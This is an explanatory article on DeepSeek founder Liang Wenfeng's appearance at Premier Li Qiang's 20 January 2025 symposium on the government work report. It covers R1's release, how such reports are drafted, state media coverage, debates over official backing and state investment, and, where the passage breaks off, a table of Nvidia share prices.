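# DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng at Premier Li Qiang's symposium of 20 January 2025

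## DeepSeek, its founder and the premier's yearly consultation

On 20 January 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, chaired a symposium in Beijing on the draft of his yearly report to the national legislature. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the artificial intelligence company DeepSeek, was one of the nine speakers, and DeepSeek released its R1 model that day. A week later DeepSeek's success set off a sharp fall in US technology shares, and many commentators cited the meeting as a sign that the company had official backing.

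A symposium (*zuotanhui*) here is a meeting where a Chinese leader hears short prepared speeches from invited guests and then responds. This one was part of preparing the government work report, the premier's annual statement of results and plans, which he delivers in March on behalf of the State Council, China's central government. Premiers had held such meetings for years before Liang attended one.

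### Liang and High-Flyer

Liang was 39 at the time. He grew up in Guangdong province, took two engineering degrees at Zhejiang University and in 2015 co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades on mathematical models rather than analysts' judgement. The fund's portfolio was worth more than 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion) at the end of 2021, according to a Reuters profile reprinted by Business Recorder. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would look beyond investing and concentrate its resources on artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable tasks. DeepSeek was founded as a separate company within a few months.

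In January 2025, DeepSeek's funding came from High-Flyer, a private hedge fund. Venture capital firms had held back because they doubted that a research company would soon give them a way to cash out, and DeepSeek closed its first big outside round, of $7 billion, only in May 2026. High-Flyer's backing left Liang free to run DeepSeek much like a laboratory. For most of its early life, the company avoided building apps, concentrated on the models themselves and published the results for other firms to build on.

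He had also rarely appeared in public. As a fund manager, he had given a keynote speech at an investment award ceremony in August 2019, and he had given the Chinese outlet Waves one interview in 2023 and another in July 2024. In the 2024 interview he complained that the Chinese technology industry had spent thirty years thinking about money and had ignored innovation. He added that the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, not the year or two that people liked to cite. Few people outside finance and AI would have read any of this. Most newspaper readers first heard of Liang through the premier's symposium, which probably helps explain why the meeting features so prominently in accounts of him.

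### R1 and the chips behind it

Engineers knew DeepSeek before R1. Its V2 model of May 2024 was so cheap to use that Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices sharply, and in December 2024 the company released V3, a large general-purpose language model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models, and its full training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, so DeepSeek spent a good deal more than that to develop V3.

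R1 is V3's base model with further training in reasoning. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and can check steps, find mistakes and start again as it goes. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which lists Liang among its contributors, describes the training. The team gave the base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check, had it attempt each problem 16 times, and rewarded the correct attempts. Training then made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. The team gave the model no examples of good reasoning at this stage. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

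That experimental version, R1-Zero, gave answers that were awkward to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The team therefore went back to the base model, first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and then put it through several more stages of training. The resulting model, R1, scored 79.8% on the same competition.

DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in mathematics, code and reasoning. VentureBeat rated it slightly lower, as nearly matching o1 across benchmarks, and noted that it cost $2.19 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), against $60 for o1. DeepSeek also put the model's trained parameters online under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell them. R1 is therefore an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek called it "fully open-source",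 which overstates its openness, since the company did not release the training data under an open licence. DeepSeek has since superseded R1 with V3.1 and V3.2 in 2025, V4 in 2026 and, from September 2026, V4.1-Flash.

Much of the surprise at R1 came from a Chinese company having made it under US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. From October 2022 they barred Nvidia from selling its best processors there. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of such chips running together for days or weeks, so a shortage can hold back even a firm with plenty of money. High-Flyer had bought early. Liang told an interviewer in 2023 that the fund had acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the restrictions took effect. Guo and colleagues used A100s for trials on a smaller model and 512 H800s to train R1; V3 had taken 2,048 H800s. The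 H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between processors, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell in China until Washington tightened them a year later. By DeepSeek's own account, therefore, it used chips that either predated the controls or complied with the first version of them. This is a lesser achievement than overcoming the controls outright, though the Reuters profile in Business Recorder presented Liang as China's hope of doing so.

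### How a government work report is made

The premier normally delivers the report on 5 March, at the annual session of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The report is about 10,000 Chinese characters long. It reviews the past year and sets out targets and tasks for the new one. The 2025 report, for example, set an economic growth target of around 5%. After the legislature approves the report, State Council departments draw up detailed plans to carry it out.

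The State Council's Research Office leads the writing, and its director has usually explained the report to the press. Shen Danyang headed the drafting team in 2025, according to CGTN's *Chief drafters expound on China's government work report* (2025). The fullest account of the process comes from Ning Jizhe, then director of the office, who told gov.cn (2015), the central government's website, that work on that year's report had started in earnest in August, that officials, think tanks and outside specialists had all contributed, and that the text had gone through 40 to 50 drafts. Other official accounts give later starting dates. A second gov.cn article (2015), from the same week, gives September, and Xinhua (2020), the state news agency, puts the start at the end of the year. On any of these dates, the drafters have a text before the premier's guests arrive in January.

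The Communist Party sets the direction for the drafters. While they were writing the 2015 report, Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, held two special meetings of senior Party figures to discuss what it should contain. So by the time anyone outside government comments on a draft, people who outrank the premier's guests have already considered its main points, including Xi, who also outranks the premier.

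The draft then goes out to government departments and regions. In 2019 the drafting group distributed more than 4,000 copies and took some 1,200 suggestions from the replies, according to gov.cn (2019). The figures were similar in 2024, when Xinhua's *Chief drafter expounds on gov't work report* (2024) reported more than 4,000 copies and over 1,100 proposed revisions. The public can also send suggestions. gov.cn's *Share your views on 2025 Government Work Report* (2024) invited them on 11 topics from December 2024 until the March session, and a similar campaign for the 2024 report drew over 1.6 million.

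Huang Shouhong, who led the drafting in both 2019 and 2024, said that his group had considered the proposed revisions one by one. He was an official praising his own procedure. Such totals don't show how much any comment changed the text, but they help put a single speech in proportion. A speaker at the premier's symposium gets a rare direct hearing from the head of government, but his speech competes with more than a thousand proposals from within the bureaucracy to influence the text.

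### The January symposiums

Li Qiang held symposiums on 20 and 21 January 2025. Liang attended the first, which Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) describes as a meeting with experts, entrepreneurs and representatives of education, science, culture, health and sport. At the second, the premier heard from the non-Communist parties, people with no party affiliation and the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium on draft govt work report* (2025). The non-Communist parties are small legal parties that accept the Communist Party's leadership, and the federation is the official body for private business.

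The State Council discussed the draft at a plenary meeting on 5 February, where Li called for further revision, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council discusses draft government work report* (2025). He delivered the report to the legislature on 5 March. Editing can continue after the speech. On the day of the 2024 speech, Huang told reporters that his group would keep revising the text in response to comments from lawmakers and political advisers.

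Earlier premiers held these meetings at much the same time of year, though the guests varied. On 31 January 2018 Li Keqiang, Li Qiang's predecessor, met nine guests from education, technology, culture, health, sport and what officials call the grassroots. According to gov.cn, the actor Huang Bo asked for more guidance and support for film and television, and Lang Ping, coach of the national women's volleyball team, asked for more public sports facilities. A man who worked in express delivery in Shanxi province, and who had sent in his suggestion through the government's website, wanted insurers to cooperate with his industry. On 15 January 2020 Li Keqiang heard from six scholars and business figures. Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, told him that tax and fee cuts had saved the firm 1.2 billion yuan, all of which it had spent on research and development, gov.cn reported.

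Guests at these meetings mostly talk about their own field and what the government might do for it, so an AI founder speaking about AI fits the pattern.

Li Qiang meets scholars, entrepreneurs and people from education, culture and sport at a single symposium. He did this on 23 January 2024, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier solicits opinions on draft gov't work report* (2024), and met the non-Communist parties the next day. He did it again on 19 January 2026, when the agenda also included a new five-year plan, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to solicit opinions on draft gov't work report* (2026). AI executives spoke both times, Robin Li of the search company Baidu in 2024 and Yan Junjie of the start-up MiniMax in 2026. The number of speakers is also fairly stable, with nine in 2018, 2025 and 2026.

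All five of these meetings fell between 15 and 31 January. The only real disruption to the cycle came in 2020, when the symposium took place in January as usual but the pandemic then delayed the legislature's session, and the premier gave his report on 22 May. According to an account on the Zhengzhou Municipal Government's website, that report took longer to draft than almost any other in four decades of reform.

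The drafting calendar is therefore enough to explain why Li Qiang held his symposium on 20 January 2025, regardless of R1. DeepSeek may have timed R1's release to the meeting, or the two may have coincided by chance. Officials must have chosen their guests before that day, when V3 was less than a month old and the public knew R1 only from a limited preview that DeepSeek had released in November 2024. Wall Street did not react until a week after the symposium. The officials probably chose Liang because of V3, the price war that V2 had started, or his reputation in the industry.

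## What was published about the meeting

DeepSeek released R1 a few hours before the symposium, if the one account that gives a time of day is right. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, reports that Liang ordered the release around noon on 20 January and then left at once for Zhongnanhai, the compound in central Beijing where China's leaders work. It cites no source for this. Yicai Global, a Chinese financial news service, confirms the date but not the hour. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, more than 1,000 kilometres south of Beijing. Liang could hardly have travelled from there to an afternoon meeting after a noon release, so he was probably already in Beijing.

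The symposium took place on the afternoon of 20 January, and *Xinwen Lianbo*, the main news programme of the state broadcaster CCTV, reported on it that evening. Yam and Ha (2025) write in *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, an article for the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran the story on its front page the next morning. China Daily's Hong Kong site had posted Xinhua's English report by 10:41 that morning.

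### The official readout

State media publish an official summary, or readout, after a meeting of this kind. In Geopolitechs's translation of the CCTV version, one sentence lists the nine speakers by name, with Liang fourth. It gives no job titles or employers and does not mention DeepSeek or artificial intelligence. Viewers who did not already know Liang's name could not tell that the fourth speaker ran an AI company, or that the company had released a model the same day.

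CCTV then gave a collective summary of the nine guests' views. It said they agreed that China had made hard-earned progress in a difficult year and "shared their insights on addressing current development challenges" and on improving the government's work. CCTV did not attribute any individual remark to Liang or any other guest.

This lack of detail is routine for Li Qiang's symposiums, so it is no sign that officials had something to hide about Liang's speech. Science and Technology Daily (2024) printed Xinhua's Chinese readout of the January 2024 meeting, where Baidu's Robin Li spoke. It follows the same pattern, with eight names without affiliations, a collective verdict that the year's achievements had not come easily, and a line about suggestions for the coming year in almost the same words. The government published more under Li Keqiang, when its website reported what individual guests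 had asked for.

Liang's place in the list probably doesn't mean much either. According to the 2024 readout, the guests spoke in the order listed, and in both years the order runs roughly by field, with business and economics towards the front and an athlete last. Robin Li was second in 2024. The officials who attended with the premier are a better guide to each meeting's standing, and they suggest that Liang's was, if anything, slightly less prestigious than Robin Li's. In 2024 Ding Xuexiang attended, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Party's top committee. In 2025 CCTV mentioned only Wu Zhenglong, the State Council's secretary-general, who ranks well below Ding.

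Most of the readout is the premier's reply. Li Qiang called for a more proactive fiscal policy (in practice, more government borrowing and spending) and a "moderately loose" monetary policy (cheaper and easier credit). He also called for technology and innovation to drive the shift to new sources of growth, and for greater efforts to raise incomes and reduce the burdens on households. The Party leadership had already settled the fiscal and monetary wording at its economic meetings in December 2024, so on those points Li was restating policy rather than answering his guests.

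Reports for different audiences left out different details. Xinhua's English text, which also appeared as CGTN's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), named none of the guests who spoke. It ended with Li asking the guests to work hard in their own fields, report on public opinion and come up with more policy recommendations, a passage missing from the translated CCTV report. China Daily's *Political Lens* (2025) covered the event in three sentences and also named no guests, so anyone who relied on these English reports would not have learned that Liang was there.

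The People's Daily also reported a call by Li to "concentrate on breakthroughs in key core technologies and cutting-edge technologies", quoted by Yam and Ha, which is in neither Xinhua's English report nor the translated CCTV one. Of the published remarks, this is the closest to Liang's business. Chinese officials use "key core technologies" for things the country cannot yet make well enough for itself, and advanced chips are usually among the first examples. But it is a stock phrase, Li was addressing a group that also included people from robotics, medicine and higher education, and nothing in the wording ties it to what Liang had said.

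### The other eight speakers

Since CCTV gave only names, outside observers had to work out who the guests were. Geopolitechs published one list, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025) has another. They agree on most of the group:

- Ren Shaobo was the Party secretary of Zhejiang University, where Liang had studied.
- Liu Jun was a senior executive of the state-owned bank ICBC.
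- Wei Hongxing worked in robotics; ChinaTalk adds that he chaired a company in the field, AUBO Robotics.
- Chen Xuedong was an engineer, and both newsletters describe him as a robotics expert.
- Du Bin was deputy director of Peking Union Medical College Hospital.
- Zou Jingyuan was a world champion gymnast and Olympic medallist.

Geopolitechs lists Chen Hongyan as deputy director of the National Library, while ChinaTalk gives the title as director of the National Center for Ancient Book Protection. Both titles can be right, because the center is part of the library.

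Zhang Hui was most likely the dean of the economics school at Peking University, as ChinaTalk reports, rather than an executive director of the Bank of China, as Geopolitechs reports. The name is common, and neither the readout nor any other official document confirms which man attended, but the make-up of the group suggests it was the dean. Zhang spoke first in 2025, and the first speaker in 2024, Ma Haitao, was an academic economist. If Zhang was the banker, two of the nine speakers came from big state banks and the only economist was Ren, who trained in political economy but attended as the head of a university.

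On either reading, Liang was the only guest from a company that builds large language models, as Geopolitechs points out.

### How the pictures identified Liang

CCTV's footage did far more than its script to make Liang known. Bloomberg Businessweek later wrote that he had kept out of sight so successfully that few people knew what he looked like until a picture from the meeting appeared. ChinaTalk quoted a Chinese reporter who watched the video and thought he looked younger than expected: "at first glance, you might think he's a student representative." The Reuters profile in Business Recorder contrasted him with the grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state companies around him.

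From 21 January, commercial news sites in China and media in Hong Kong identified the young man in the footage as DeepSeek's founder. The footage also spread outside China. On 28 January, the Malaysian newspaper The Star posted *Footage shows DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng in meeting with Chinese Premier* (2025), a short video item based on CCTV footage of Liang speaking with Li and other officials.

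CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, had made the connection explicit the day before. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025) introduced Liang to foreign readers under a picture of him speaking at the symposium, with a caption naming him, his company and the premier. A week earlier, CGTN had run Xinhua's report of the meeting without mentioning him. DeepSeek had become better known in the meantime. Its app had reached the top of Apple's free download charts in China and the United States, as Zhao's article mentions near the start. The article does not mention share prices. CGTN last updated it at 21:41 Beijing time, less than an hour before trading opened in New York on the day of the market fall.

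The profile also suggests that CGTN had no special access to the company. Zhao took Liang's views from his two published interviews with Waves and the size of his team from LinkedIn. DeepSeek appeared to have fewer than ten staff there, although the R1 paper alone lists well over a hundred contributors. Zhao repeated the official description of the symposium's guests and agenda but did not report what Liang said at the meeting.

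### What Liang told the premier

Only one account of Liang's speech is known. On 26 January The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that he had told Li Qiang export controls on advanced chips were still a bottleneck. The Wire China (2025) listed the article the next day under the headline *Silicon Valley Is Raving About a Made-in-China AI Model*. The article was mainly about the warm American reception of DeepSeek's models, and the exchange with the premier was a detail.

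The remark fits Liang's July 2024 interview with Waves, in which he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that the bans on shipments of advanced chips were. On 22 January 2025, The Paper, a state-backed news site in Shanghai, quoted him as saying that DeepSeek had "no financing plan for the short term" and was short of high-end chips, not cash, according to Yam and Ha.

This makes the Journal's account more believable, but it also weakens the agreement as evidence, because anyone who had read the Waves interview, or The Paper that week, could have guessed what Liang would tell a premier who asked for his views. The account rests on anonymous sources in a single newspaper, who may have been in the room, seen the prepared text of his speech, or heard about it from someone else. It is probably accurate, since Liang had good reason to raise chips with the premier and guests at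 these meetings usually talk about their own industry's needs.

Geopolitechs argued at the time that DeepSeek had reason to complain about chips even though it had just matched OpenAI on a small budget. The newsletter said that DeepSeek was already short of processors, that a larger successor to V3 would need far more computing power, and that later generations of reasoning models might need as much again for their additional training. Efficient methods reduce the cost of a model of a given quality, but a laboratory that wants a better model next year will tend to spend the savings on a bigger training run. The AI consultant Dylan Patel, whom The Paper also cited, thought that DeepSeek had closer to 50,000 advanced chips than the 10,000 Liang had spoken of.

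CGTN's profile left out the chip bans. Zhao quoted Liang on chips, but from a different passage of the same 2024 interview. There, Liang attributed Nvidia's lead to the whole Western technical community and said that many Chinese chips failed to develop because they had no such community behind them. In that passage the remedy lies with Chinese industry, whereas the remark in the Journal concerned American policy. Liang seems to have held both views, though each article reported only one of them.

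A transcript of uncertain authenticity, which spread online in July 2026, is consistent with the Journal's report. It is a long record of Liang speaking to investors. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the investor meeting to May and the leak to 23 July. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, posted an English translation, and Gelonghui, a Chinese investment site, carried the Chinese text with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* drew on minutes of the meeting and gave the same warning. In those minutes Liang says that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", and traces differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek paused a new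 round of fundraising after posts about the investor meeting went viral. The company evidently took the leak seriously, but the pause does not confirm that the text is accurate.

The 2026 minutes, even if genuine, could not confirm what Liang told the premier sixteen months earlier. They would show that he was still worried about chips but had changed his view of funding. In 2024 he had said that funding was not the problem. In the minutes he attributes the gap to restrictions on buying advanced processors and to China's smaller investment in AI.

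## Whether the invitation was an official endorsement

Most people who wrote about Liang's invitation to the symposium took it as an official endorsement, a public sign that the state approved of him or his firm, but they disagreed about what followed from it.

Officials must have chosen the symposium's guests before R1 came out, so they can't have been rewarding its success. Reuters, in the profile that Business Recorder reprinted, therefore gets the timing wrong when it takes the invitation as Beijing's recognition of DeepSeek's role in "potentially upending the global AI order".

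ChinaTalk also read the invitation as political recognition, but expected it to have drawbacks. A "national champion" may find it easier to get state-backed money and government contracts, but officials may also start to take an interest in how it is run. The newsletter mentioned golden shares, which are small state holdings with special rights over a company's decisions, and noted that Chinese regulation of AI had so far been fairly light and mostly about content.

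The Economist took a different view in "DeepSeek poses a challenge to Beijing as much as to Silicon Valley", published on 29 January 2025 (a Chinese version appears in cnyes' *【DeepSeek】DeepSeek創始人梁文鋒的故事*). On this account, High-Flyer had paid for its own computing and had often annoyed securities regulators, who thought quantitative funds profited from market crashes. Its 10,000 A100s were part of a 1 billion yuan project in 2021, when only four other companies in China had that many advanced chips. The state had spent heavily on catching up with Western computing but had achieved less than it wanted. If that is right, the officials who invited Liang were associating themselves with a success they had done little to produce.

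*Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued nearly the reverse, crediting a decade of state money, policy incentives and public-private partnerships as well as DeepSeek's engineers. Both views can be partly true. Liang studied at a public university and hired mainly from others like it, so he benefited from public spending, as most Chinese technology founders have. But that spending supported a whole sector, so it is weak evidence about DeepSeek's own relations with the government.

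Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish whether the state approved of DeepSeek, supported it with money or contracts, or directed its work. An invitation is decent evidence of approval, but it is weak evidence of support and even weaker evidence of direction, because a government can invite people it does not pay or direct.

### The AI guests of 2024 and 2026

Robin Li of Baidu spoke at the premier's symposium in January 2024, a year before Liang, according to Science and Technology Daily. Baidu had announced China's first rival to ChatGPT ten months earlier. Zhang's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium* is therefore mistaken in describing Yan Junjie of MiniMax as only the second guest from an AI company to attend, after Liang, unless "AI company" means a start-up that works only on AI.

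Every January since he became premier, Li Qiang has therefore heard from the head of a company that builds large language models, a different company each time. His officials seem to reserve a place for the field, much as they do for sport. A swimmer spoke in 2024, a gymnast in 2025 and a badminton champion in 2026.

The invitation probably meant that officials thought Liang a creditable representative of Chinese AI and did not expect him to embarrass the premier. That is modest approval, and it is hard to read more into a guest list that also included a gymnast and a specialist in ancient books. Wei Hongxing of AUBO Robotics received the same approval at the symposium, and it would be odd to call AUBO a national champion on that basis.

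ChinaTalk's observation that Liang was invited ahead of the heads of China's biggest technology companies is stronger evidence. Officials had one place for AI and gave it to the little-known founder of a company less than two years old, so they must have been following the field closely enough to know that DeepSeek mattered. But the place goes to someone new each year, so the invitation does not show that officials ranked DeepSeek above other companies. Yan was invited shortly after MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, where investors valued it at nearly HK$120 billion ($15.4 billion), and his invitation does not necessarily mean that Beijing had come to prefer MiniMax to DeepSeek.

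### Whether Beijing timed the release

Several American analysts suspected that the timing of R1's release was politically motivated. Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that the innovation was real "but the timing of the release is political in nature". CSIS's *The Evening* reprinted the remark with his explanation that showing export controls to be futile was an important goal of Chinese foreign policy. He compared the release to Huawei's launch of a new phone in 2023, during American and Chinese talks over the controls.

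The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security institute, agreed. Its *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025) called the release an apparently calculated move to shake confidence in American AI during Donald Trump's first week in office. Yasir Atalan went furthest. Three other Chinese laboratories had announced models to rival o1 at about the same time, and he wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that the government had probably orchestrated the releases.

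Allen's point has some merit. Trump took office on 20 January, the day of the release, and the outgoing administration had proposed new caps on chip exports a week before. If the Chinese government wanted the new president to doubt the controls, it could hardly have chosen a better moment. But this argument rests on motive, and none of the three analysts offered evidence that an official had asked DeepSeek to publish on a particular day. They also did not rely on the premier's symposium, since the audience they had in mind was in Washington.

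Liang's reported remark to the premier is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If he did tell Li Qiang that afternoon that export controls were still a bottleneck, he contradicted what the release was supposed to prove. This doesn't refute Allen, because what governments say abroad often differs from what they are told at home.

The Lunar New Year, which fell on 29 January, offers a simpler explanation for Atalan's cluster of releases, because nobody would have had to organise it. Fortune (2025) pointed out that many Chinese companies were issuing models before the holiday. Companies want their work out before staff go home. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, but had no place at the symposium.

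It also makes the coincidence with the symposium less striking. If DeepSeek was always going to release R1 in the last twelve working days before the holiday, and the symposium had to fall in the same period, the chance of both landing on one day was about one in twelve. A coincidence that unlikely is noticeable, but it is far from sufficient evidence that the timing was planned.

If officials paired the symposium with R1's release for publicity, they made poor use of it, since the evening news did not mention DeepSeek or its model. It is more plausible that Liang knew about the meeting and wanted R1 out before he met the premier. That would have been the company's decision, and the only evidence for it is the release date.

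In April, Allen gave a House subcommittee a longer account of the company but did not return to the timing. In *DeepSeek*, he traced the company's methods to High-Flyer. Trading firms often own their data centres and work to make them faster and cheaper to run, so DeepSeek inherited the machines and people who knew how to use them efficiently. This explains where R1 came from without assuming that the state commissioned it, but it does not rule out political timing.

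### Xi's meeting with private companies

Liang's attendance at a second symposium, four weeks after the premier's, is much better evidence of approval. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met the heads of private companies in Beijing, joined by Li Qiang and two other members of the Politburo Standing Committee. By then officials knew about R1's impact, and Liang and the other guests were all there as business leaders.

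Liang was not one of the speakers. Xinhua's *习近平在民营企业座谈会上强调 民营经济发展前景广阔大有可为* lists six of them, from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming and food group New Hope, Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and Xiaomi, and does not mention Liang. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, confirmed his attendance from a social media post by Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet of the state broadcaster's parent company. The post also mentioned Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, who was not among the six either.

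Xi promised private companies fair access to markets and action against arbitrary fines and inspections. He also asked them to serve the country and warned that no company could escape investigation if it broke the law. His assurances were to private business in general, which had been through several difficult years. Liang's presence put DeepSeek among the companies that Xi wanted to reassure and be seen with, but did not single it out as a speaking slot would have.

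Robin Li did not appear in the footage, and Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by about 7% that day as investors noticed his absence. He had spoken to the premier only thirteen months earlier. Any approval conveyed by an invitation to the premier's January symposium evidently doesn't last long, or investors don't think it does.

### Adoption and policy

State bodies began using DeepSeek's models within weeks of R1's release. In February 2025 China's three state-owned telecoms operators and the oil company Sinopec announced they had added the models to their systems, and districts of Shenzhen used them for government paperwork. This helped DeepSeek's reputation, and local officials would not have rushed to install software from a company in disfavour.

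Government adoption of R1 probably brought DeepSeek little money, because R1 is an open-weight model that a city government could adopt without signing a contract with DeepSeek or even telling the company. Officials also had obvious reasons besides politics to use R1, since it was free, performed well, and worked in Chinese on their own machines.

The government work report is a more direct test of whether Liang's speech had any effect. The 2024 report announced an "AI Plus" initiative to spread artificial intelligence through the economy. The 2025 report continued it and added support for the wide use of large models and for AI phones and computers, intelligent robots and "embodied" AI (AI that controls a physical machine). Neither report names DeepSeek.

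The line about large models was new, but the evidence linking it to Liang is weak. The drafters already had a text when he spoke, and by January 2025 large models were hard to leave out of any plan for the digital economy. The emphasis also differs from his, since he had avoided applications and his reported complaint to the premier was about chips. On computing, the 2025 report mostly continues existing policy, because the 2024 report had already called for a national computing network. The case for crediting Liang is about as strong as the case for crediting Wei Hongxing with the passage on robots.

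### State money

State investors supplied about 2% of DeepSeek's first big outside funding round and about 27% of its second, in October 2026. These percentages come from details that The Information, an American technology publication, obtained for *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarised those details in Chinese.

The second round raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion). State investors supplied roughly 28 billion yuan of this, compared with about 1 billion in the first round. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two securities firms each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan. But the largest investments were private, with 10 billion yuan from Tencent and another 10 billion from the battery maker CATL and its chairman together.

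Company records support part of this. Zheng (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reported that the records list 31 new partners in the entity that holds the second-round investors' shares, including the state telecoms operators. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) also lists the operators as partners. The records therefore identify the main state investors, but the 27% figure is based on a leak.

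This is real support, but it came 21 months after the symposium and can be explained without politics. The round valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan, and the company was preparing to sell shares on Shanghai's technology market, so a state-owned insurer had the same reason to buy as any other investor. Unnamed sources told The Information that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and it feared the AI boom might end. The state's telecoms operators and insurers have that much money to invest, so a company that suddenly wants it will approach them.

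The terms gave the investors very little power. The second-round entity holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to Zheng, and its outside partners have no votes. If state investors supplied 27% of the money in that round, it gave them less than 5% of the company. In the first round, which Zheng dates to June, Liang put in about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan. The other investors had to buy through an entity he controlled, give up their votes and hold their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner.

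In the first round, only the national AI investment fund did not have to accept those terms. This exemption is the nearest thing so far to the golden share that ChinaTalk had warned about. The fund's stake is tiny, at about 1 billion yuan in each round, and neither Zheng nor Eastmoney mentions a veto or a board seat. But a golden share can give a government large rights through a small stake, so the published size of the holding does not rule one out.

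### Travel, chips and claims of control

The reports that come closest to showing that the government directed DeepSeek's work all rely on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported around the end of February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Two weeks later The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. Neither the company nor the government confirmed this. If the reports are accurate, the government had begun to treat DeepSeek's staff as a national asset, which is roughly the scrutiny that ChinaTalk predicted. The reports do not show that the government told DeepSeek's engineers what to build.

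The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems. This is the best evidence that the state tried to influence DeepSeek's technical choices. It also suggests that the influence had limits, since DeepSeek apparently gave up on training with Huawei's chips when it did not work. This happened after R1's release, so it can't show that the state was directing the company when Liang met the premier.

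OpenAI nonetheless told the US government in March 2025, in a submission on American AI policy, that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized, state-controlled" (Lehane, 2025). Lehane mentioned neither symposium and gave no figure for the subsidy. His case for control was mainly legal: Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and the Party could compel it to alter its models to cause harm. OpenAI was a competitor asking for favourable rules on copyright and exports, which is a reason for caution about its wording, but the legal risk is real.

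The same risk exists with any company in China, including the many whose founders have never met a premier. Lehane conflated the power to compel a company with running it from day to day.

US lawmakers made a longer case the following month, citing DeepSeek's location in a subsidised technology district in Hangzhou, its ties with a state-backed laboratory, and code on its login page that connected to China Mobile. They did not cite the symposiums either. China Mobile has since become a shareholder in DeepSeek.

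Both were probably right to leave the meetings out. An official who wanted to give DeepSeek orders would be unlikely to do it in front of other guests and a television crew. Washington's more serious allegation is that DeepSeek has worked for the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services. TechRadar reported in 2026 that the US government had come close to blacklisting DeepSeek over this allegation, but that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

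## The meeting's place in the market shock

The share price of Nvidia, whose chips most large AI models run on, rose over the four US trading days between the symposium and the market's fall on 27 January. That rise alone makes it hard to argue that news of the meeting frightened American investors.

US exchanges were closed on 20 January for a public holiday, which coincided with Trump's inauguration (S&P Global, 2025). US prices could not reflect either R1 or the symposium until 21 January.

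### The price record

The Nvidia closing prices below come from StatMuse. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, represents the broad market. Its closes for 22 and 23 January come from Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 1/23/2025* (2025), those for 24 and 27 January from the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025), and the last close from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025). The 17 January close is inferred from the 1.74% gain that ETF Trends (2025) reports for the week to 24 January. The figure for 21 January is approximate.

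| Date | Nvidia close | S&P 500 close | DeepSeek and related news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 17 Jan | $137.71 (+3.1%) | about 5,997 | Last US trading day before R1 |
| Mon 20 Jan | Market closed | Market closed | DeepSeek releases R1; Liang speaks at the symposium |
| Tue 21 Jan | $140.83 (+2.3%) | about 6,050 (+0.9%) | Chinese media identify Liang; Trump announces Stargate |
| Wed 22 Jan | $147.07 (+4.4%) | 6,086.37 (+0.6%) | The Paper quotes Liang on the shortage of chips |
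| Thu 23 Jan | $147.22 (+0.1%) | 6,118.71 (+0.5%) | A Chinese company with a link to High-Flyer begins a steep rise |
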